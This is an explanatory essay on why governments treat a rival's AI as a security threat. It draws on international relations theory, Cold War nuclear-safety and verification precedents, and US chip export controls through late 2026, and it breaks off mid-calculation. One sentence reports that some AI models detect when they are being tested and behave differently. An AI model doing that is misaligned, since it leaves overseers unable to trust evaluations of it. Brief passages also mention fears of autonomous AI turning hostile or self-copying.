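# When states treat a rival's AI as a security threat and refuse to cooperate

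## What makes one state see another's AI as a threat

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule that restricts China's access to American artificial intelligence (AI) chips, including chips in third countries that Chinese companies use remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That same day, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose account of the meeting appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

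A rival state is one that another government treats as a competitor for power or a possible enemy. A threat judgement is that government's decision that a rival's AI capability endangers its security. Many refusals to sell chips, let foreigners use a model, allow a foreign model onto government computers or hold talks stem from such judgements, though not all do. Governments that have made these judgements still cooperate with the rival on some matters. International relations scholars have studied how states come to see threats since the 1950s, mostly by looking at fleets, missiles and alliances. Their accounts only partly fit AI.

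### Cooperation and its refusal

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue a common goal separately, and collaborate when they pursue the goal jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed shared intentions about AI without setting up any joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, collaborated when they ran a testing exercise together.

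By this distinction, the Shenzhen understanding is coordination, since each side can keep humans in charge of its own forces without the other's help. A government can coordinate with a rival it deeply distrusts because it doesn't have to share secrets, staff or equipment. Researchers cooperate too, and Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Cooperation on AI between the two governments has remained much more limited.

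Non-cooperation ranges from refusing to share or talk, through denying goods and access, to sabotage. At the mild end, a government declines a meeting or keeps its test results to itself. Denial goes further because it deprives the rival of something it could otherwise have got. States usually do this through export controls, which are legal rules that forbid or license sending goods, software or know-how abroad. Banning the rival's products at home is a roughly comparable step. The most extreme form is sabotage, where one state deliberately damages the other's AI projects. A rival can attribute silence to indifference or a busy schedule, but it can hardly explain sabotage that way. Refusal alone does not prove that a state sees a threat, since states also withhold technology to protect their own firms' sales.

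### Capability times intent

In a 1958 article on threat perception and armaments, the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat a government perceives is its estimate of how much harm another state could do multiplied by its estimate of how much that state wants to do it.

Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, a state that lacks either one poses no threat, however much it has of the other. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, applies the formula to AI. AI can raise capability by letting an actor work on a larger scale and at machine speed. It can also make intent harder to judge when people delegate decisions to systems whose behaviour outsiders may misread.

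Suppose a state rates another's capability and ill will from 0 to 10 and multiplies the two to estimate the threat. A strong friend with capability 9 and ill will 1 scores 9, and so does a weak enemy with capability 1 and ill will 9. Few defence ministries would plan for them in the same way, partly because misjudging motives matters more when the other state is strong. If each estimate of ill will is one point too low, correcting it doubles the friend's score to 18 but raises the enemy's only to 10. The guess about a strong state's motives also has to stay right for years. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that leaders who sincerely accept things as they are cannot bind their successors to do the same.

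A scale that starts at zero also cannot represent good will. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, describes a family of models in which intent ranges from good will to malice. If good will counts as a negative number, a strong friend with an intent of −1 scores −9, and the score falls further as the friend grows stronger. This agrees with Jervis's observation that a state will welcome an increase in the power of another state it sees as a likely ally.

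*Deterrence and Perception* (Jervis, 1982) holds that judging what would count as harm is generally easier than judging whether an opponent will carry out a threat. Singer's formula leaves out how vulnerable the judging state is. The Federation of American Scientists includes vulnerability in a larger formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, but warns readers to treat it as a rule of thumb because attackers adapt to defences and the factors are not independent.

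### Walt's four sources of threat

Stephen Walt, another American political scientist, argued in 1985 that states form alliances against threats, and that a threat has four sources: aggregate power (population, industry, armed forces, technology), geographic proximity, offensive power, and aggressive intentions. The older view, that states band together against whoever is strongest, has trouble explaining why most of the world's industrial countries sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was weaker overall, but it was nearer to Western Europe and Japan and looked more aggressive to them.

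Proximity is harder to apply to AI than to armies. Distance weakens an army, but a model can be downloaded across a border, so a neighbour's AI is not obviously more alarming than that of a state an ocean away. This reasoning does not extend to chips and data centres, which have physical locations. Offensive power applies to AI more easily, because it distinguishes AI that helps a state attack others from AI that only makes it richer. Walt gave no formula for weighing the four sources of threat against each other, so it is easier to use his account to explain why a government felt threatened than to predict when one will.

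Walt also left the rival's form of government off his list, and he thought ideology a weaker force in alliances than politicians tend to claim. Jervis gives a reason to consider ideology anyway. In a bargain, a state most fears keeping its side while the other cheats, which at worst could lead to the loss of its sovereignty. That loss is greater if the winner doesn't share the loser's ideology and culture, so extreme differences in values make conflict worse. The two positions are compatible because Walt was explaining which states others ally with, while Jervis was explaining how much a state stands to lose.

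### The security dilemma

Jervis's larger argument is about states that only want to keep what they have. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were partly right, but that they often overlooked the threat the Royal Navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

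Singer's formula can show how the spiral starts if the estimate of intent depends on capability. Suppose a state raises its capability from 4 to 6 for its own protection. Its neighbour cannot see the motive, takes the increase as a sign of ambition, and raises its estimate of ill will from 2 to 3. The perceived threat, capability times ill will, rises from 8 to 18. Capability has grown by half, but the perceived threat has more than doubled, and the neighbour now has reason to arm in turn.

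Jervis argues that how bad this gets depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Together, these two variables produce four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma is milder: peaceful states can often all be secure at once |
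| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; a state that buys attacking arms gives warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking arms |

Most periods of history come closest to the milder dilemma at the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case, with arms races and a rush to mobilise. Yet Jervis thinks it would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their technology. Defence had the advantage, but they believed attack did, and this mistake about the technology was enough to make the dilemma acute.

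In Jervis's framework, AI belongs mostly with the technologies whose offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software may also help attackers exploit them faster. Whether AI favours attack or defence is harder to settle, and the answer may differ between cyber operations, biology and the battlefield. The think tank recommends that governments delay wide access to capabilities that favour attackers and build up the defensive uses, in an attempt to shift the advantage from attack to defence.

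Jervis adds that officials who know their own motives are defensive tend to assume the rival knows it too, so they take the rival's objections as proof of guilt. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country with aggression in mind had cause to fear it. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious to avoid a needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. A government can therefore understand the security dilemma and still not know which kind of rival it has.

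### Threats that leaders declare

Singer, Walt and Jervis all treat a threat mainly as something that a government estimates, well or badly. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde ask how an issue becomes a security issue, a process they call securitisation. Someone with authority, such as a political leader, declares the issue a danger to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and claims that this justifies measures ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or bans without the usual debate. The attempt succeeds only if the audience that matters, which may be a legislature or the public, accepts the claim. They therefore see a threat as partly made by the act of declaring it, and they take no position on whether the danger is real.

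Applying the theory to AI means looking at the words officials use. In the Bureau of Industry and Security press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department called the chips covered by the November rule "super intelligence" chips (the Trump administration's term for AI in general) and warned of uses that "threaten U.S. national security". Such phrases are routine in export control and do not show securitisation by themselves, but they shift the argument away from trade, where officials expect to weigh costs against benefits.

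Jervis argued that third countries judged whether extra nuclear missiles mattered largely by following the American debate, and that American spokesmen could have reduced the political value of a Soviet lead by steadily saying it meant nothing. If he was right, talk about who is winning in AI affects how large a rival's capability looks. Securitisation explains threats by how officials talk about them, but officials may declare a threat because they have found one. To separate the effect of the speech from the effect of the evidence, a historian would need to know what officials knew before they spoke.

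### Five criteria

Taken together, these accounts yield five criteria on which a government can judge a rival's AI.

- Capability is how much power the AI adds. It comes from Singer's first factor and from Walt's aggregate and offensive power, and a government applies it when it withholds chips because they would train stronger models.
- Intent is what the rival wants. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, and a government reasons in the same way when an ally's military AI reassures it and a rival's does not.
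- Regime is who governs the rival. It follows from Jervis's point about ideology, and the November rule comes near it by turning on where a data centre's customer, or the customer's parent company, has its headquarters.
- Conduct is what the rival does with AI. Other powers mistrusted Bismarck after 1871 because of his earlier wars, and Bessent appealed to conduct in November when he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models at work in cyberattacks.
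- Control is whether the rival can keep its AI safe and secure. Xi appealed to it in Shenzhen, by the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), when he urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

How threatening a rival's capability seems to a state depends on the state's own position as well as the rival's. In Jervis's account of the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Governments that expect a lead in AI to be decisive will be frightened by a smaller advance than governments that expect to catch up.

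Intent, regime and conduct overlap because nobody observes intent directly, so officials infer it from who rules a country and what the country has done. The distinction still matters because it affects whether a rival can improve its standing. If officials judge the rival by its conduct, it can change that conduct, for example by stopping a hacking campaign, which it can do in a month. It has almost no way to improve its standing if they judge it by its regime, because it will not change its form of government to obtain chips.

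Control gets the least attention in the classic accounts. Jervis discusses it briefly through the Stag Hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if each stays at his post but go hungry if one leaves to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so none wants the hunt to fail. One may still desert because he misunderstands the situation, cannot control his impulses, or fears that another hunter is unreliable. The others then lose the stag even though no one wished them harm.

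### Why AI is hard to judge

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The same language model can summarise patient records in a hospital and intelligence reports at an army headquarters. An arms inspector can recognise and count missile silos, but cannot tell from the outside whether a data centre full of AI chips is doing civilian work, military work or both.

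Capability, supposedly the easier of Singer's two estimates, is also hard to observe. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a jump on a benchmark, a standard test of models, may not carry over to reliable work in the field, while a failed deployment does not prove that the underlying progress is not real. Some models detect that they are being tested, which makes the test a poor guide to how they will behave elsewhere. Developers have difficulty explaining how their systems reach a result, so even a rival willing to disclose everything could not fully say what its model can do. Evidence of a capability also tends to arrive after the capability itself, so a government must either risk acting too late or act on a guess about a rival it already distrusts.

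States find it harder to judge a rival's intent because private firms and open research communities, rather than governments, build many of the most advanced AI systems. States can also act through contractors or with tools that anyone can buy, and then deny involvement. A cyberattack that used a Chinese or American model is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of what the Chinese or American government intended.

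A state can also be a threat because it is careless. Suppose a state has capability 9 and no ill will. Singer's product is 0, which implies the state is no threat, but its laboratories may still leak a dangerous model to thieves or release a system that does unintended harm. One crude fix is to add a figure for carelessness to the figure for intent before multiplying. With carelessness at 2, the score becomes 9 × (0 + 2), or 18, twice the weak enemy's score of 9. This fix is only an illustration, since nobody has a unit for carelessness.

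Two bodies of research on industrial accidents disagree about how far careful operators can prevent them. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out normal accident theory in 1984, argued that accidents are to be expected wherever parts interact in complex ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Such accidents require no malice and often no negligence. Researchers studying high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, found that constant vigilance and learning from mistakes can keep such systems safe for long periods. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that those habits survive easily under rapid innovation and competitive pressure, conditions that describe the AI industry fairly well. How much control matters also depends on what people expect AI to become. Those who see it as an ordinary, if powerful, technology worry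 about theft and accidents, while those who expect highly autonomous systems worry that a rival's AI could itself become hostile. The evidence for that so far comes from artificial test settings, and researchers dispute what the results mean.

Control differs from the other criteria in what it recommends. If a rival is hostile, a government has reason to keep it weak. If a rival is careless, the government has some reason to help it be careful, because the accident may not stop at the border. Managing a risk that no country can manage alone is one of the main reasons Bucknall and colleagues give for cooperation between rivals. They also list four ways in which work on AI safety could backfire:

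1. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on human ratings of its answers is one of these.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps the state that shares.
3. It could expose secrets. A joint study of how AI might attack power grids or networks would require each side to describe its own.
4. It could give a malicious partner an opening, for instance to plant a hidden way into software that both sides then use.

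The size of these dangers depends on what the two sides share. A method for verifying how much computing power was used to train a model probably does nothing to improve the model, whereas shared computing resources could serve almost any purpose, including harmful ones.

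## Sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union

In the early 1960s, American officials decided the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons more tightly, and they told the Soviets about a device for doing so. Writers on AI often cite this episode as a reason to help China make its AI safe. Throughout the same years, the United States and its allies ran an embargo to keep the Soviet Union behind in technology.

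### A lock on the bomb

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, so neither a thief nor an officer acting without orders can set the weapon off. The early devices were electromechanical switches, little more than combination locks. In June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying PALs for all the nuclear weapons it had placed, or would place, with NATO commands, including weapons for both American and allied forces.

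The Soviet Union is usually said to have learned of the locks from a public speech. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them that December at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), holds that it shared only the concept. If Ding is right, Washington withheld the circuit designs and the way the lock joined the warhead, but a competent weapons designer can work these out after learning that a coded switch can sit in the arming circuit.

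The American motive was clear, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans as surely as a deliberate one. Bucknall and colleagues add that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The disclosure therefore improved Soviet control of nuclear weapons while adding little to Soviet capability. It may have added something, because a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely and closer to the front, as the United States was doing in Europe.

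The disclosure's effect on Soviet practice is hard to establish. Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to stop officers from firing weapons without orders, and might have fitted locks anyway.

### Simple devices and complicated ones

Ding uses declassified documents and interviews with nuclear scientists to compare American decisions about helping four nuclear powers: the Soviet Union, Russia after 1991, China and Pakistan. The United States had some reason to fear an accident or a theft in every case, so fear alone cannot explain why it helped some of these countries more than others. Ding attributes the difference mainly to how complicated the technology is.

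A government can share a simple safety device by describing it in a speech, but sharing a complicated one requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working beside people who already have it. The helpers then have to visit, ask questions and answer them, and each answer may reveal something about their own weapons. Ding concludes that states share complicated safety technology only where their scientists already have working relationships. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, draws a similar lesson from the PALs, that contact between experts now may decide whether cooperation is possible later.

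Later, more complicated PALs sit deep inside the warhead, and some disable it after too many wrong codes. This makes it hard to explain fully how they work without also explaining part of the bomb's design.

American and Chinese weapons scientists were meeting in the 1990s, but Washington did not give China the help with PALs that it had given Moscow thirty years earlier. Ding's explanation is again that explaining the modern devices risked exposing American designs. The public record of that decision is thin, and other explanations fit it too. Fear of Chinese espionage was growing, and by the end of the decade it had ended the laboratory exchanges. The two countries were also far from equal. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that was eager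 to learn, and the United States as leading in all three. The two governments did cooperate in those civil fields, so Washington was not refusing all help with nuclear safety.

### Measuring each other's explosions

Soviet and American weapons scientists had no comparable contact until the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) of 1988, the other Cold War precedent that writers on AI often cite. It grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but the US Senate had never approved the treaty, and its members doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

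van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain where the doubt came from. Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from the size of the waves it sends through the Earth, using a formula of this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that come from tests of known yield. The correction accounts for differences in geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well, so a Soviet test looks larger than an American test of the same size. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

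In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring agency accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Half the correction would lower the estimate for the Alaskan explosion from 300 kilotons to about 155, which is still nearly double the true yield and just over the treaty limit. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

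Officials also misinterpreted the random error. They described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But the Soviet Union could not have relied on this error to hide a violation, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below and was equally likely to register above 600. Combining estimates from independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the error. If each method is accurate to within a factor of K, combining Z of them gives a factor of K^(1/√Z), so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6 and three give about 1.5.

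President Reagan wanted a different technique, called CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens gives the yield. The method requires a lot of help from the host. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the visitors must know exactly where the device sits and what surrounds it.

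Moscow preferred seismic measurement. The December 1987 agreement allowed either method and called for explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The United States set off the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set off the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured the yield each time.

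Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons, as planned, and that the Americans had not broken the treaty. The CORRTEX figures did not prove a breach either. Washington claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 could come from a true yield of about 125. American officials had been slower to allow for such error when judging Soviet tests. After the second explosion, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should accept its routine use.

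Negotiators then finished new verification rules for the treaty and for a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and the Senate unanimously consented to both treaties in September 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the two tests with making ratification possible and says cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists began with them. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk to American physicists mattered more than the monitoring methods.

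Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations, which wanted to continue testing, promoted CORRTEX partly to stall. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for policing a complete ban. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had put its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Pentagon, described the same strategy in print in 1988. The experiment did get two old treaties through the Senate, but by then they restrained little because more accurate missiles had made very large tests less important.

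### What the West withheld

The argument over yields might have been shorter if the United States had put a seismic station inside the Soviet Union earlier. It proposed one at Obninsk in 1979, and the Soviet government agreed a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan. The United States decided that its new controls on technology transfer ruled out sending the seismograph, and so gave up better information about Soviet testing to keep the Soviets from getting the instrument.

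The United States coordinated its export controls with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris from 1950. CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement, with no treaty behind it, and every decision had to be unanimous. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes three lists: one for munitions, one for atomic energy, and one for industrial goods that also had military uses. Members seldom argued over the first two. They divided the industrial list by how strictly they would treat each item:

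- List I held goods under embargo, which a member could sell only if the whole committee granted an exception.
- List II held goods that members could sell up to a set quantity.
- List III held goods that members could sell freely, provided they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

The Western allies could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons, and did not want to try. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that the allies relied instead on better technology as a "force multiplier", so civilian goods could matter as much as arms if they narrowed the technology gap.

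The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), an early-1980s document that the agency later released, gives two criteria for choosing items: how well the Soviet Union could make the item itself, and what military use it might have. Before each review, American officials also considered whether neutral countries already sold the product, whether a buyer could substitute something else, how fast the technology was changing, and whether an engineer could learn to make the product by taking it apart. None of these criteria took into account whether a product would make the Soviet Union less likely to cause an accident.

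The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. The value of goods granted exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half the requests came from the United States, although it was known for wanting the strictest embargo. Many were for computers, which few other countries could supply. After the Afghan war began, the United States persuaded its partners to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions, according to the National Academies.

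### How far the analogy carries to AI

Washington could tell Moscow about warhead locks without trusting it, because it could want Soviet warheads to be secure while treating the Soviet Union as an enemy and denying it computers. RAND argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, but warns that such help could also advance China's AI. It regards sharing risk-management protocols and incident reports as less risky than technical work. Bucknall and colleagues go somewhat further and think joint technical research on verification may also be suitable for rivals.

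The PAL precedent fits best where the safety measure is separate from the model. A laboratory can describe how it reports accidents, or how many people must approve a risky action, without revealing how it trains its models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state might also share techniques that reliably stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, if these revealed nothing sensitive. That condition may be hard to meet. Engineers could add a lock to a finished warhead, but much of a model's restraint comes from its training, often from the same methods that make it more useful.

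Tests for dangerous knowledge raise a problem closer to that of the later PALs. To judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know what competent help looks like, and sharing the full test would reveal some of that knowledge. A government could share the general procedure but keep the questions secret, much as Washington may have shared the concept of the lock but not its design.

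A safety technique can make a rival stronger even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers can use safety advances to make a system fit for deployment. An army has good reason to keep unreliable AI away from its weapons, but if it learns to make the AI reliable, it can use it widely. Nuclear locks carried a milder form of this risk, because the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal and could threaten the United States with or without them.

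Supporters of the analogy can reply that the United States accepted that risk in 1962 because it judged the risk of an unauthorised launch to be greater. But most of what a laboratory knows about making a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) behave safely is more complicated than the simple locks of 1962. On Ding's reasoning, the closer precedent for American policy towards China may be the 1990s, when the safety technology had become complicated and the United States withheld it.

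## American controls on chips and computing power

American policy on AI chips since 2022 is closer to CoCom's embargo than to the warhead locks. Training and running an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. Washington can't inspect a Chinese laboratory's models, but it can license the sale of the chips that train them. Its controls therefore target computing power, or compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, has changed its rules on who can get compute several times in four years. China has been among the most restricted countries throughout, while the treatment of countries in the middle has varied widely.

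### Military uses, then three tiers

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that it was limiting their sales of certain chips to China. Broader rules followed on 7 October. BIS, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), justified them by the role of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment in "enabling military modernization", including the development of weapons of mass destruction, and in human rights abuses. The bureau also cited China's "intent and ability to use these items" against American interests, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Intent and ability are almost exactly Singer's two factors. BIS's examples were nuclear weapons, intelligence gathering and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The surveillance does not directly endanger the United States,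 so BIS was objecting to China's conduct at home as well as its military power.

The 2022 rules controlled commercial goods several production steps away from any weapon. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, the Biden administration had decided that China's ability to make its own advanced chips was a national security threat. BIS therefore restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, limited what American citizens could do for Chinese chipmakers, and claimed authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. CoCom's members had agreed on their embargo unanimously, but the United States imposed these controls alone and against one country.

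Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning in a speech shortly before. He said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan was thinking about relative gains, meaning how much more one side gains from a deal than the other. Under the older approach, a sale that helped both countries was acceptable as long as the gap stayed wide enough. If the lead must be as large as possible, any sale that narrows it does harm, even if the buyer's aims are peaceful.

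Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits, mainly because the links between them were slower. In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with one for performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) reports that BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries. BIS linked the controls to China's "military-civil fusion strategy", under which the Chinese government seeks to turn civilian technology to military use. By this argument, any Chinese company may pass its computing power to the army, so an official deciding on a licence mainly needs to know that the buyer is Chinese and has little need to examine it further.

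In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), BIS's figure for a chip's computing power, and sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, such as Britain and Japan, could import chips with few limits.
- Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the export-control list of countries under an American arms embargo, could expect refusal. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
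- Everyone else fell in between. Most buyers in one of these countries had to share an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The rule also controlled exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed-weight models. Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* describes a combination of limits on destination, volume and end user.

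Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel were all in the middle tier, although American officials did not call them enemies. BIS put them there mainly because it doubted that they could keep the chips, or the use of them, from China. It had some reason to worry about countries in this tier. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies.

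The Diffusion Rule had two conflicting aims. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House warned that countries of concern were using AI, "including U.S.-made AI", for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", which is a reason to sell widely. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, replied that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers.

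The Trump administration sided with the industry. In May 2025 BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would drop the rule. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American" innovation and objected to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class. BIS kept the controls on China. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* that a new plan for tiers appeared in March 2026, but the Commerce Department withdrew it little more than a week later after American AI companies objected.

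### Selling China the second-best chip

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in exchange for the licences.

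The H200 was a much larger concession, since it has the same TPP as the H100 and better memory. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 ended the "presumption of denial" for such chips, under which BIS refused nearly every application, and promised to consider each case. BIS, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set two technical limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An exporter must also show that:

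- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has checked that the chips are as weak as the exporter claims.

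At the same time, the government raised tariffs on the same class of chips, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government can collect the tariff because the chips have to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China.

BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and wanted China's computing capabilities not to "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". It was still concerned with relative gains, but its target was looser than Sullivan's. He wanted the largest possible lead, while the volume cap allows up to one H200 to go to China for every two that go to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion.

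Few of these sales seem to have happened. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there was a "paucity of orders" for it. Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so the low sales are limited evidence about Chinese demand.

### Following the computing power abroad

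A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one in another country. BIS had advised for years that the export rules do not cover a business selling computing capacity, because it ships nothing to its customer. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, the restrictions depend on who uses a chip as well as where it is.

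A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, certain foreign companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. To calculate a chip's TPP, regulators take the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, double it because each step is two operations, and multiply by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers performs about 989.5 trillion steps a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

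TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 2 × 8 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

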